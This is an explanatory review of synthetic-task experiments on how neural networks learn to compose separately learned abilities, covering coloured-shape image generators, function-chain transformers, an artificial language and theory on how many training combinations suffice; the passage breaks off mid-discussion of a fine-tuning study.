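# Synthetic-task experiments on how neural networks learn to combine abilities during training

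## What these experiments are and why they use synthetic data

In synthetic-task experiments on composition, researchers create an artificial data source, train a small neural network on it, and test the network repeatedly during training. They want to know when, and under what conditions, a network becomes able to combine things it learned separately.

In a simple experiment from *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They then gave it the label for a small blue circle, a kind of picture absent from the training data. A network can learn to change color from the large circles and size from the red ones, then combine the two changes to draw a small blue circle. If it has only memorized the three kinds of picture, it will draw something close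 to one of them, which is roughly what Park and colleagues' networks did early in training.

Researchers call success on the small blue circle compositional generalization, which means performing correctly on combinations that were absent from training but whose parts are known. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for chains of text-processing functions such as sort and filter, where a network trains on some chains and then has to carry out others. In both settings, an atomic ability is the ability to carry out one operation alone, such as turning red into blue or sorting a string, and a composed ability is the ability to carry out a combination of operations.

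The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of abilities being combined. One task in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses chains of five functions, drawn from a set of 20 plus one that leaves its input unchanged. There are 3,125 possible chains if each function is restricted to its own position, and about 4 million if any function can go anywhere. Ramesh and colleagues point out that if a network can compose its abilities, a benchmark that tests each ability separately will badly understate what the network can do. Such a benchmark is enough if the network can't compose them.

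The word "emergence" also needs care. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual loose sense as the sudden learning of a specific capability as data, model size or computation increases. This covers any sharp rise in a measured ability, whatever the cause. Some researchers think the jumps are an artifact of scoring methods that give no partial credit. Lubana and colleagues reply that scores that do give partial credit sometimes jump too, and complain that the field had never defined the term. The dispute matters for regulation because risk-based rules for AI assume that someone can anticipate a system's capabilities.

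### The networks and how they train

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network some examples, computes a loss (a number measuring how wrong the outputs were) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This shift is called a gradient step, and in its simplest form it replaces each weight w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small constant called the learning rate.

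Researchers measure training time in these experiments by counting gradient steps. For example, Park and colleagues define the speed at which a network learns a concept as one divided by the number of gradient steps it needs to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen class. With enough checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from particular steps, researchers can later test the network at any stage of training.

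Most experiments in this field use one of two kinds of network. The first is the autoregressive transformer, the design behind large language models. It predicts each token in a sequence from the ones before it, where tokens are words, parts of words or, in toy tasks, arbitrary symbols. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1, and about 4.6 when p is 1%. When the network generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so it can write out an intermediate result and then use it.

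A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Attention moves information between positions by computing, at each position, a weight for every earlier position and mixing in their contents according to those weights. The feed-forward sublayer applies the same small network to each position separately.

The second kind is the conditional diffusion model, which generates images. During training, a program adds random noise to an image and gives the network the noisy image and a label. The network has to predict the noise. If ε is the noise and ε̂ is the prediction, the loss is the average of (ε − ε̂)² over the pixels. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, with the label influencing what the image shows. The label can be a sentence, as in commercial image generators, or a short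 list of numbers.

Researchers also need a way to assess thousands of generated images without inspecting each one by eye. One tool is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts one property from a weighted sum of its inputs. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses three linear probes to judge the shape, colour and size of each generated object. Ramesh and colleagues instead apply linear probes to a transformer's internal activations, to find the layer at which a piece of information becomes readable. This second use calls for more caution, because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

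Finally, these experiments differ in how often they repeat examples. In online training, the data source produces fresh samples at every step, so the network is unlikely to see any sample twice. Lubana and colleagues train this way, and they use it to separate their results from grokking, in which performance on new examples rises sharply long after the network has fitted a fixed training set. Explanations of grokking that rely on a phase of perfect memorization hardly apply when there is no fixed set to memorize. Other studies do reuse data, such as that of Okawa and colleagues, who make many passes over 5,000 images. In both cases, a new sample is not necessarily a new combination. For example, an online data source can keep producing red circles in new positions while the experimenter withholds every small blue circle.

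### Why large models cannot settle the question alone

Testing a large model directly, instead of a toy network, gives results that are hard to interpret. In 2023, Ramesh and colleagues gave ChatGPT arithmetic problems that chained sums, squares and cubes. It solved several that they thought unlikely to be in its training data, then got another one wrong. As they note, an outsider cannot tell whether such a model composes its abilities or has memorized relevant examples. Pruthi and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that the training sets of large language models were still largely unknown, so a combination that looks new to the tester may have appeared in training.

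Failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the prompt may not have elicited it. In image generators, one network usually turns the text into numbers and another draws the picture. If the first network doesn't clearly distinguish two concepts, a failed image doesn't show whether the second can combine them. Okawa and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing text with three-digit labels, such as 000 for a large red circle.

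Okawa and colleagues give their own example of a puzzling failure, from Stable Diffusion v2.1, a public image generator of the time. It could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when the prompt asked for a coloured panda, it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead. They suspected that the training images contained no pandas in other colours. This is a reasonable guess, but it can't be confirmed without control over the training data.

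These particular failures are now history. On GenEval, a standard test of whether a picture contains the right objects, colours and counts, the best score was 0.61 in 2023 and recent models reach about 0.90, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. They had to write much nastier prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131, to bring the best dedicated image model down to 23.9 out of 100. Language models have moved too. A LessWrong post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of questions that require it to chain two facts without writing anything down. (One example asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died.)

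However, a better score alone does not show whether a model has become better at composing abilities or whether a larger training set has left fewer combinations that are really new to it.

Cost is also a problem. To find out what makes a composed ability appear, researchers have to change the training data, train again from scratch and see whether the timing shifts, preferably many times. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates a cost of roughly $100,000 for a single training run of a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. That is too expensive to repeat for every data mixture researchers want to test.

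### Toy networks as model organisms

Okawa and colleagues justify using synthetic data by analogy with biology. Neuroscientists study mice and fruit flies because they can control and measure them in ways that are impossible with people, and they use what they find to form hypotheses about the human brain. Small networks trained on synthetic data can similarly help researchers form hypotheses about large generative models. Researchers choose every combination in the training set and know the correct answer to every test in advance. They can also remove one class of picture, or make red and blue look more alike, while keeping everything else fixed.

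In the same paper, Okawa and colleagues warn that their observations "should not be considered definitive conclusions" that carry over directly to large models, just as a mechanism found in mice does not go straight into human medicine. They hope to supply concepts, possible causes in the data, and hypotheses for others to test at scale.

The warning that results from synthetic tasks may not carry over to large models deserves more weight than such caveats usually get. Okawa and colleagues' main setup has three properties with two values each, which gives eight classes of object, and every picture has a clean label. Photographs from the internet are far less neat. A toy experiment can refute a sweeping claim, since one small transformer that combines abilities disproves the claim that transformers can't. It can also show that some cause is sufficient to produce a sudden jump in performance.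 But only experiments on large models can show whether the same cause is at work in a commercial model.

Related work gives some reason to think that results from synthetic tasks carry over to larger models. Allen-Zhu compared network architectures on synthetic tasks, using models with under 100 million parameters, and found that the predictions largely held for language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. But those predictions were about which architecture works better, so they are weak evidence at best about when composition appears in training.

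Synthetic data doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Pruthi and colleagues argue that findings on transformers have been inconsistent partly because researchers split combinations between training and test sets ad hoc, including in studies where every training example was known.

### From whether to when

From the late 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that neural networks merely associate things, and so could not explain how a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this thought experiment into a test called SCAN, which has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" is paired with a left turn and a jump. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running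 summary of it.

When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random between training and testing, the best network got 99.8% of the unseen ones right. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best average was 20.8%. The hardest test was the one most like the "dax" example. The networks trained on "jump" by itself and on many combinations of the other verbs, then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best result was 1.2%.

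The results depended heavily on which combinations were in the training set, even though this study became the standard citation for failure. When Lake and Baroni held back combinations of "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network reached 90.3% accuracy. Their explanation is that the left-turn action also occurs inside many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had already practised it in context, while the jump action occurred only with the lone word "jump". Adding 8 combinations of "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

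Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, simplified the problem further. Their atomic task is a lookup table that maps each of the eight 3-bit strings to another, so that 001 might become 110. The mapping is arbitrary, so the network has to memorize it. Composing two tables means looking up the result of the first in the second, and the network had to output the results of both lookups. With eight tables there are 64 ordered pairs. For each pair, the networks trained on six of the eight inputs and were tested on the other two. This is an easier test than "jump" because every pair had already appeared in training.

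Even so, only about 2% of 50,000 networks got more than 80% of the test items right. A separate experiment showed that the networks were capable of solving the task. Liška and colleagues directly trained a network's internal state to follow a scheme they had designed by hand, and it then answered 96% of atomic and composed items correctly without ever training on a composed one. Ordinary training seldom found a solution, and whether it did seemed to depend on minor accidents, such as the order of the tasks.

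Later studies also reported mostly negative results. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up to SCAN, in which networks had to rearrange familiar words into new phrases like "jump around right", confirmed the earlier finding. Convolutional networks, which have a different design, did better, but their errors were not systematic. By 2021, transformers had the same poor reputation. In 2023, Ramesh and colleagues described the earlier literature as "usually demonstrating a negative result" and then proposing some remedy.

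Most of these tests scored a network after training. In 2023, a group around Harvard's Center for Brain Science and NTT Research, the Californian research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, began studying when in training composition appears and which features of the data make it appear earlier or later. Hidenori Tanaka, Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana were its core members, with co-authors at several other universities. Tanaka trained in physics as well as neuroscience and machine learning, and the approach resembles experimental physics. NTT Research (2025) describes it as building "systematically controllable spaces of AI" and watching how the AI learns step by step. The group's main papers use three such spaces: pictures of coloured shapes, chains of functions applied to strings of symbols, and an artificial language with its own grammar.

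## Building a testbed from shapes, function chains or an artificial language

A testbed for composition needs a fixed set of parts, a rule for combining them, a way to tell the network which combination to produce, and a program that checks the result. The simplest testbed uses pictures of single shapes.

### Shapes on a concept graph

Okawa and colleagues describe each picture by its concept variables, which are properties such as shape, colour and size. Each variable takes one of a few concept values, which in their main experiments are circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small.

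A concept class fixes some of the variables and leaves the rest free. "Small blue triangle" is one class, and its pictures can still differ in anything the label leaves out, such as where the triangle sits. The concept distance between two classes is the number of variables on which they differ:

d(C, C′) = Σᵢ I(cᵢ ≠ c′ᵢ)

Here, I equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. A large red circle is at distance 1 from a large blue circle and at distance 3 from a small blue triangle.

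The concept graph has a node for each class and an edge between every pair of classes at distance 1. With three two-valued variables, the graph is a cube with 8 corners and 12 edges. Each edge represents a change in one property, so it corresponds to an atomic ability. Okawa and colleagues call the distance only a "null model" because it counts every change equally. A change of colour may alter far more pixels than a change of shape.

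The basic training set contains large red circles and the three classes next to them on the cube: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. This is the smallest set in which each property changes by itself. Three of the four missing classes (large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles) are at distance 1 from the nearest training class, and the fourth, small blue triangles, is at distance 2.

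Anyone rebuilding the experiment should name the classes in words, because the published three-digit labels are inconsistent. For example, 001 means a small blue circle in one passage and a large blue circle in another. This matters because Okawa and colleagues place small blue triangles at distance 2 from the training set, but the distance would be 1 if the set included small blue circles.

The 5,000 images are 28 × 28 pixels, and each shows one object on a blank background. The network is a U-Net, a standard design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. The network receives the label at every enlarging stage.

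To score the network, a program generates 50 images for each class and passes them to three linear probes, one each for shape, colour and size. An image counts as correct only if all three probes agree with the label. A softer version of the score multiplies the three probes' probabilities. Random guessing on each property would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The small blue circle experiment of Park and colleagues is a variant with two concepts, colour and size, and finer control over how different the classes look. The four classes form the corners of a square graph. Three are used in training and the fourth is withheld. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels and shows a circle in a random position.

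The label in this variant is a list of numbers: the red, green and blue levels of the circle, and its size. For a typical red circle, the program might pick a red level between 0.7 and 0.9 and green and blue levels between 0.1 and 0.3. This lets the experimenter adjust the concept signal, which Park and colleagues define as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

where G is the program that turns a list of concept values z into an image. In other words, the signal of a concept is how much the image changes when that concept changes slightly. For a strong colour signal, the average red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the average blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). For a weak one, they are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so the gap in the red and blue levels falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

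When Park and colleagues bring the averages closer together, they also narrow the spread of shades within each class by the same factor. Otherwise, red and blue would lie closer together relative to their spread, and a network might get the unseen class right by ordinary interpolation between similar shades. The experimenter could then mistake this for an effect of the signal.

### Chains of functions

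The order of operations usually matters in the testbed of Ramesh and colleagues, whereas a small blue circle looks the same whether one thinks of it as made small or made blue first.

Each input begins with task tokens, which name the functions to apply. Six data tokens follow, chosen at random from a vocabulary of ten. The network has to apply the functions to the data tokens in the order listed. Every function turns one six-token string into another, so any function can be applied to the output of any other.

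There are two families of functions:

- A bijection replaces each token according to a lookup table in which no two tokens have the same replacement. It uses the same table at all six places. With ten tokens there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible tables.
- A permutation keeps the tokens and rearranges their places, in one of 6! = 720 ways.

Composing two bijections always gives another bijection, and composing two permutations always gives another permutation. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also means that two different chains can compute the same function, which is a problem when choosing test combinations.

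An example with two data tokens instead of six shows how a chain works. Let F1 add 3 to each digit and let F2 multiply each digit by 3, with both keeping only the last digit of the result (arithmetic modulo 10). Both functions are bijections on the digits 0 to 9. Multiplying by 2 would not be a bijection, because 0 and 5 would both become 0.

Start with 4 1. F1 turns it into 7 4, and F2 turns 7 4 into 1 2, since 21 ends in 1 and 12 ends in 2. In the reverse order, F2 turns 4 1 into 2 3, and F1 turns that into 5 6. The training sequences look like this:

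| Chain | Direct format | Step-by-step format |
|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | F1 F2 4 1 1 2 | F1 F2 4 1 7 4 1 2 |
| F2, then F1 | F2 F1 4 1 5 6 | F2 F1 4 1 2 3 5 6 |

In standard mathematical notation, the first chain is F2 ∘ F1, with the function that acts first on the right. The task tokens are in the opposite order.

The arithmetic is only there to make the example easy to follow. F1 is an arbitrary symbol to the network, which has to learn separately what F1 does to each digit.

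In the main version, chains have five positions, and the 20 functions are divided among them, four to each. Any position can also hold the identity function, which changes nothing. A chain is in order if every function is in an allowed position, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 restricted chains. If any of the 21 functions can go in any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 chains. Ramesh and colleagues give this as the number of out-of-order chains, but it includes the in-order ones. Excluding them leaves 4,080,976.

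The network needs to know very little to compute all of these chains. If the functions are bijections, it has to memorize 20 lookup tables with ten entries each, or 200 entries in total, and the rest of the task is composing them.

Displacement measures how far a chain departs from the standard order by counting the places whose function belongs to a different position. A chain whose functions belong to positions 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 has a displacement of 2.

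Ramesh and colleagues gave each function a fixed position to imitate a bias in real training data. Multiplication, for example, appears on the web mostly with numbers of one to three digits, so a language model rarely sees it in other settings. They also tried a version without this bias, in which all five positions share the same four functions. This version also has 3,125 chains, but only 1,365 are distinct, because moving the identity within a chain doesn't change what the chain computes.

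The training set has 100,000 sequences, all in the same format. With five functions and six data tokens, a sequence has 17 tokens in the direct format and 41 in the step-by-step format. The loss covers every token, including the random data tokens, which no network can predict. Each random token adds at least log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the loss on average, so even a perfect network has a loss well above zero.

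Accuracy is a better guide. For each chain, Ramesh and colleagues test the network on 1,000 inputs and compare the last six tokens of its output with the correct answer. They give credit for each correct token, so guessing scores about 10%.

### An artificial language

In the first two testbeds, every combination of parts is valid, but in natural language many grammatical sentences make no sense. A telephone can ring, for example, but it can't walk. Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language with such restrictions. A network learning this language has to work out which unseen combinations are valid, as well as how to produce them.

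The sentence structure comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing a unit, such as a verb phrase, with smaller units. A program applies the rules until only parts of speech are left. When a unit has several possible replacements, the program chooses one at random with fixed probabilities.

| Unit | Replacement (probability) |
|---|---|
| Sentence | subject phrase + verb phrase (1.0) |
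| Subject phrase | subject unit (0.8), or subject phrase + conjunction + subject phrase (0.2) |
| Verb phrase | linking verb + description (0.4), or verb + preposition + object phrase (0.4), or verb phrase + conjunction + verb phrase (0.2) |
| Object phrase | object unit (0.7), or object unit + conjunction + object phrase (0.3) |
| Subject unit | adjective + subject (0.8), or subject alone (0.2) |
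| Object unit | adjective + object (0.8), or object alone (0.2) |
| Description | adjective + descriptor (0.8), or descriptor alone (0.2) |

For example, the pattern "adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.20. Some rules can apply to their own output, which could make sentences grow without limit, so Lubana and colleagues cap them at 75 tokens. The published rules cannot produce adverbs, but the sample sentences include some, so an exact rebuild has to start from the researchers' released code.

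The restrictions on meaning are called type constraints. The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. Both groups are divided equally among 10 non-overlapping concept classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Pairing an entity with a property is valid if and only if both belong to the same class.

A program links each entity at random to 15% of the properties in its class, or about 270, and the training sentences use only these pairs. Each class has 90 × 1,800 = 162,000 valid pairs, of which about 24,300 can appear in training. Across the whole language, almost 1.4 million valid pairs never appear in training.

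Two entities in the same class share about 0.15 × 0.15 × 1,800 ≈ 40 properties, while entities in different classes share none. A network that detects this overlap can group the entities into classes, then identify which of these unseen pairs are valid by extending the properties of one entity to others in its class.

To turn a sentence pattern into a sentence, a program fills in the verbs first. It then chooses objects that can undergo the action and subjects that can perform it. For each descriptor, it uses the sentence structure to find the entity being described, then picks one of that entity's properties. Adjectives for entities and adjectives for properties come from separate groups. Adverbs, linking verbs, prepositions and conjunctions are unrestricted. The language has 200 verbs, 20 adjectives, 20 adverbs, 3 prepositions, 2 linking verbs and 2 conjunctions.

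The network trains on three tasks. In the examples, eAdj and pAdj are adjectives for entities and for properties:

| Task | Share of training | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 80% | none | eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496 |
| Unscrambling | 10% | has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5 | the same sentence in its original order |
| Conditional generation | 10% | subj5 descriptor1496 | a valid sentence that contains both words |

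Each task has its own scores. For free generation, a parser tests whether the sentence follows the grammar, and a type check tests whether its entities, verbs and properties belong together. A grammatical sentence with a random descriptor passes the descriptive part of the type check about one time in ten, because there are ten classes. For unscrambling, a program compares the output with the original sentence, either as a whole or token by token. For conditional generation, it counts how many required words appear.

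### Network and training settings

A rebuild also needs the settings below. The "passes" row shows how often the network sees the same example.

| | Shapes, three concepts | Shapes, two concepts | Function chains | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | U-Net | U-Net with 64, 128 and 256 channels | transformer with 12 layers, 12 attention heads, width 120 | transformer with 2 layers, 2 attention heads per layer, width 128 |
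| Learning rate | chosen by search between 0.0001 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003, falling to 0.00006 | 0.001 throughout |
| Batch size | chosen by search between 32 and 256 | chosen by search between 32 and 256 | 512 | 128 |
| Passes | many over 5,000 images | many over 6,144 images | 100 over 100,000 sequences | fresh sentences at each of 100,000 steps |
| Test sample | 50 images per class | 32 images per class in each of 5 runs | 1,000 inputs per chain | 1,000 sentences in each of 3 runs |

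These experiments are small. A standard run of the two-concept variant took Park and colleagues about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, which made it practical to repeat with different random seeds and signal strengths.

### Choices that affect the result

Task tokens and numeric labels rule out an unclear instruction as the cause of a failure. But in one experiment, Park and colleagues deliberately introduced ambiguity to imitate real captions, which leave things out. People rarely write "red strawberry", for instance, so a model may never learn that redness and strawberries are separate. They trained on coloured circles and triangles and removed "red" from some share of the labels for red triangles. If every label for a red triangle omits "red", nothing in the data shows whether "triangle" refers to the shape alone or to the colour as well.

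The artificial language has some ambiguity that looks unintended. Suppose a scrambled sentence has a subject and an object, each with an adjective. The rules for filling in words allow either adjective to go with either noun, so there are at least two valid answers, but only the original counts as correct in the whole-sentence score. A network that had mastered the language would still lose points on such sentences, so results from the parser and the type check are better evidence of what the network has learned about the language than a perfect match in unscrambling.

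Another choice is whether concepts should vary independently. Park and colleagues assume that they do, so P(z) = Π P(zᵢ), and the program that makes the pictures can change a circle's colour without changing its size. This independence no longer holds in the training set once the experimenter withholds a class. With equal numbers of large red, large blue and small red circles, half of the large circles are blue but none of the small ones are, so the correlation between being small and being blue is −0.5. In the three-concept version, with four equally common classes, the correlation is −1/3.

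Every experiment of this type has some such correlation, because withholding a combination creates it. The network can fit the training data perfectly while treating "small" as partly meaning "red". The test therefore measures whether the network separates two concepts despite a correlation between them, and a designer should report how strong that correlation is.

The same problem can affect the probes. Okawa and colleagues describe training theirs on the diffusion model's training data. A colour probe trained without small blue objects might rely on size to predict colour, and would then misjudge pictures of the withheld class that the experiment is meant to test. Training the probes on every class, including the withheld ones, is safer and doesn't compromise the test, because the image generator is never trained on the probes' data.

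The choice between repeating examples and generating fresh ones affects the timing that these experiments try to measure. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how transformers learn to pick out the few relevant tokens in a long sequence. According to their conference slides, this takes longer when the data are more diverse, and repetition can speed it up. Switching from 5,000 fixed images to an endless supply may therefore change when an ability appears, even if the training classes stay the same. It's best to keep repetition fixed when comparing training sets, and then vary it separately.

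Automatic scoring is most reliable for function chains, where a program can compute the one correct answer. It is least reliable for images, because a probe with two possible outputs labels every picture red or blue, even if the object is purple or missing. Okawa and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probes' labels with averages of the generated images. Scoring can also be slow. A run with the artificial language took about 12 hours, or roughly four days when the tests included conditional generation, because the network tended to generate very long sentences to include the required words.

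Scoring is harder still with more realistic data. When Okawa and colleagues repeated their experiment on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, their classifiers were 96% accurate on gender, 86% on smiling and 95% on hair colour. If the errors are independent, all three are right about 78% of the time, so even a perfect image generator would score about 78%. On the synthetic shapes, the probes made no errors on test images.

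Each testbed gains this control by leaving out a large part of what composition means in practice. The shape pictures contain a single object, so they can't represent a relation such as "the circle to the left of the triangle". They also have no hierarchy, such as a wheel that is part of a car. Park and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, noting that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

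Function chains add order, but the functions always run in a single sequence. No function takes two inputs, and no step depends on a condition. Every function is also reversible, so none resembles summing or filtering a list, where the output contains less information than the input. Many everyday uses of composition, such as finding all the late orders and totalling their value, need these operations.

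The artificial language comes closest to covering relations and hierarchy, because its verbs connect subjects to objects and its phrases sit inside larger phrases. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) criticizes most earlier research on the internal mechanisms of language models for using Markov chains, in which each token depends only on a limited number of preceding ones, and argues for data with nested structure. The artificial language partly addresses this criticism.

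The only hierarchy in the artificial language is in its grammar. Its ten concept classes have no subclasses and never overlap, whereas a real dog is both a mammal and a pet, and shares different properties with the other members of each group. The language also has no operations to carry out in sequence, so researchers can use it to study how a network learns which things go together, but it is poorly suited to studying multi-step calculation.

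## Choosing which combinations to train on

Once the testbed works, the experimenter chooses which combinations to train the network on and which to hold back for the test. Synthetic experiments can separately vary the number of different combinations (variety), the number of examples (quantity) and the size of the network (scale). This makes it easier to tell which one matters than it is with commercial models, which have grown in all three at once.

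### How few chains are enough

Ramesh and colleagues fixed the training set at 100,000 sequences, so training on more chains of functions meant fewer examples of each. In the step-by-step format, where the training data include every intermediate result, training on 31 to 100 of the 3,125 in-order chains (1% to 3%) was enough for nearly perfect average accuracy on all of them.

Training on atomic abilities alone did not work. Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on 21 chains in which at most one function changed its input and the rest were the identity. These chains included every function in its usual position, but never applied one non-identity function to the output of another. The network did worst on chains of four or five functions. Adding just ten in-order chains, for a total of 31, enabled the network to compute nearly all the others.

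The number of active functions in the training chains also matters. When every training chain had exactly two, the networks failed on most in-order chains. They succeeded only when the training chains had at least three. A network trained on 50 random chains did poorly on chains with few active functions, which are rare in a random sample. This weakness is hard to see in the average accuracy because only 181 of the 3,125 chains have two or fewer active functions.

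Out-of-order chains were harder. The networks generalized to them only when the training data included some, and training on 100 of them was only partly successful. Accuracy fell as more functions moved from their usual positions and as more functions were active. None of the training sets that Ramesh and colleagues compared enabled the networks to master all of the roughly 4 million possible chains.

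Ramesh and colleagues also repeated the in-order experiment with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a memory that they can keep or erase at each step. After training on 50 chains, several LSTMs scored above 99% on those chains, but the best score on the other chains was 28.8%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Transformers succeeded with the same data, so variety does not help every architecture equally. However, the paper reports only a dozen LSTM configurations. In the lookup-table task of Liška and colleagues, about 2% of recurrent networks found a mostly compositional solution. If the rate were the same here, there would be about a four in five chance that none of a dozen runs found one.

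### Why the number can be so small

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, offer a theory of how many combinations a learner needs. Suppose that each task is a chain of T steps and that each step has D options, which makes Dᵀ possible tasks. They prove that some learner can train on

n ≥ D ln(100DT)

randomly chosen tasks and then, given enough worked examples of a new task, identify all its steps with at least 98% probability.

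The formula makes sense as a condition for coverage. A random task leaves out a particular option at a particular step with probability 1 − 1/D, so the probability that n tasks all leave it out is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are DT option-step pairs, so the probability that at least one is missing from all n tasks is at most DT · e^(−n/D). This bound falls to 1% when n = D ln(100DT).

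For the in-order chains of Ramesh and colleagues, D and T are both 5, so the formula gives about 39 chains, which is within the range of 31 to 100 that worked in practice. Doubling the length to ten steps would raise the formula's result only to about 43, while the number of possible chains would grow from 3,125 to almost 10 million.

The match is encouraging, but the theorem assumes an idealized learner with unlimited examples of each training task. It also assumes that a wrong rule for any step gives visibly wrong results, whatever the earlier steps were. This excludes a rule such as "apply this function correctly if all the earlier functions were the identity, and otherwise do something else". A real transformer could learn that rule and still get all 21 single-function chains right. That may be why those chains weren't enough, even though they cover every option at every position.

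To see how close real transformers come, Abedsoltan and colleagues used parity tasks. Each task has a secret set of k positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. The prompt contains solved examples, from which the network has to work out the secret positions. Each example shows the running answer after every secret bit. (Without these running answers, the networks stayed close to chance however many tasks they trained on.)

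With 15-bit strings, 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, and the number needed hardly changed as k rose from 3 to 7. There are 455 possible tasks at k = 3 and 6,435 at k = 7, so in the largest case the network trained on less than 2% of them.

The theory fitted less well when the task was to translate a word through a sequence of languages. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the sequence, much faster than the logarithmic growth the theory predicted. Abedsoltan and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate from step to step. A few hundred training tasks were still enough for about a million possible sequences.

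### Which gaps a network can fill

The theorem covers tasks chosen at random. A training set much larger than the formula requires can still fail if it leaves out certain tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues showed this with 10-bit strings and three secret positions listed in ascending order, which gives 120 possible tasks.

In one experiment, the network trained without the eight tasks whose secret set included both bit 4 and bit 6, and it scored 96.2% on those tasks. In another, it trained without the 20 tasks in which bit 5 was the second secret position. Its accuracy on those was 45.6%, no better than chance, even though it had trained on the other 100 tasks and seen bit 5 as both the first and the third secret position.

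So a network can handle a pair missing from training if it has seen both members in the right places, but it may not handle a part in a new place. The out-of-order failures in the function chains look like the same problem. Experimenters therefore have to treat "bit 5 in second place" as a separate part and include it in training.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, describe a further requirement. Their tasks are built from modules, which are sets of network weights. A program adds a few modules together in varying proportions to make a small "teacher" network. The network under test has to reproduce the teacher's outputs from a description of the mixture. Every module has to appear somewhere in training, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. With colored shapes, for example, the second condition would fail if red and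 blue appeared only on circles and triangles while green and yellow appeared only on squares and stars.

These conditions are necessary for such tasks, but similar coverage wasn't sufficient in an image experiment by Okawa and colleagues. Their training set contained every shape, colour and size, but no two classes differed only in size. The published labels are inconsistent here too, but the results make sense if the four classes were large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. In that case, every small object in training was a blue triangle. When asked for small circles, the network generated small triangles.

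In principle, a network that treated the three concepts as independent could work out the effects of shape and colour from the large objects, then attribute whatever was left in the small blue triangles to size. Instead, the network learned to associate "small" with "triangle". If the four classes were equally common, the correlation between the two was about 0.58, compared with −0.33 in the basic training set, where small objects are always circles. Moving one class on the concept graph was enough to make the basic training set fail.

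### Trying to repair a bad training set

Okawa and colleagues tried to correct the mistake by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data. They added one class at a time. Large blue triangles should have been informative, because they differ from small blue triangles only in size. But the network still drew small triangles when asked for small circles, even with a learning rate as high as in the original training.

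Adding small red or small blue circles caused a different problem. The new pictures overwrote what the network had already learned, such as the shape and colour of large blue triangles.

This result comes from one small network and one deliberately awkward training set, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't teach composition. A useful control would be to train a new network on all five classes from the start. If it succeeded, that would mean the order of exposure had caused the original failure; otherwise, the cause would be the choice of classes.

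*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) provides a clear counterexample in language models. Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on a task with coloured grids. The model saw three pairs of input and output grids and had to write a program that turns each input into its output. Before fine-tuning, it could not do this at all. The training data had 450 programs with one operation and 100 with two.

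The results depended heavily on which two-operation programs were used. Some of these programs are equivalent to a single operation. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in this language. Ma and Anand call a program irreducible if no shorter program does the same thing. They also chose the grid pairs in the prompt to rule out as many one-step explanations as possible, since recolouring a symmetrical grid and then flipping it looks the same as recolouring it alone.

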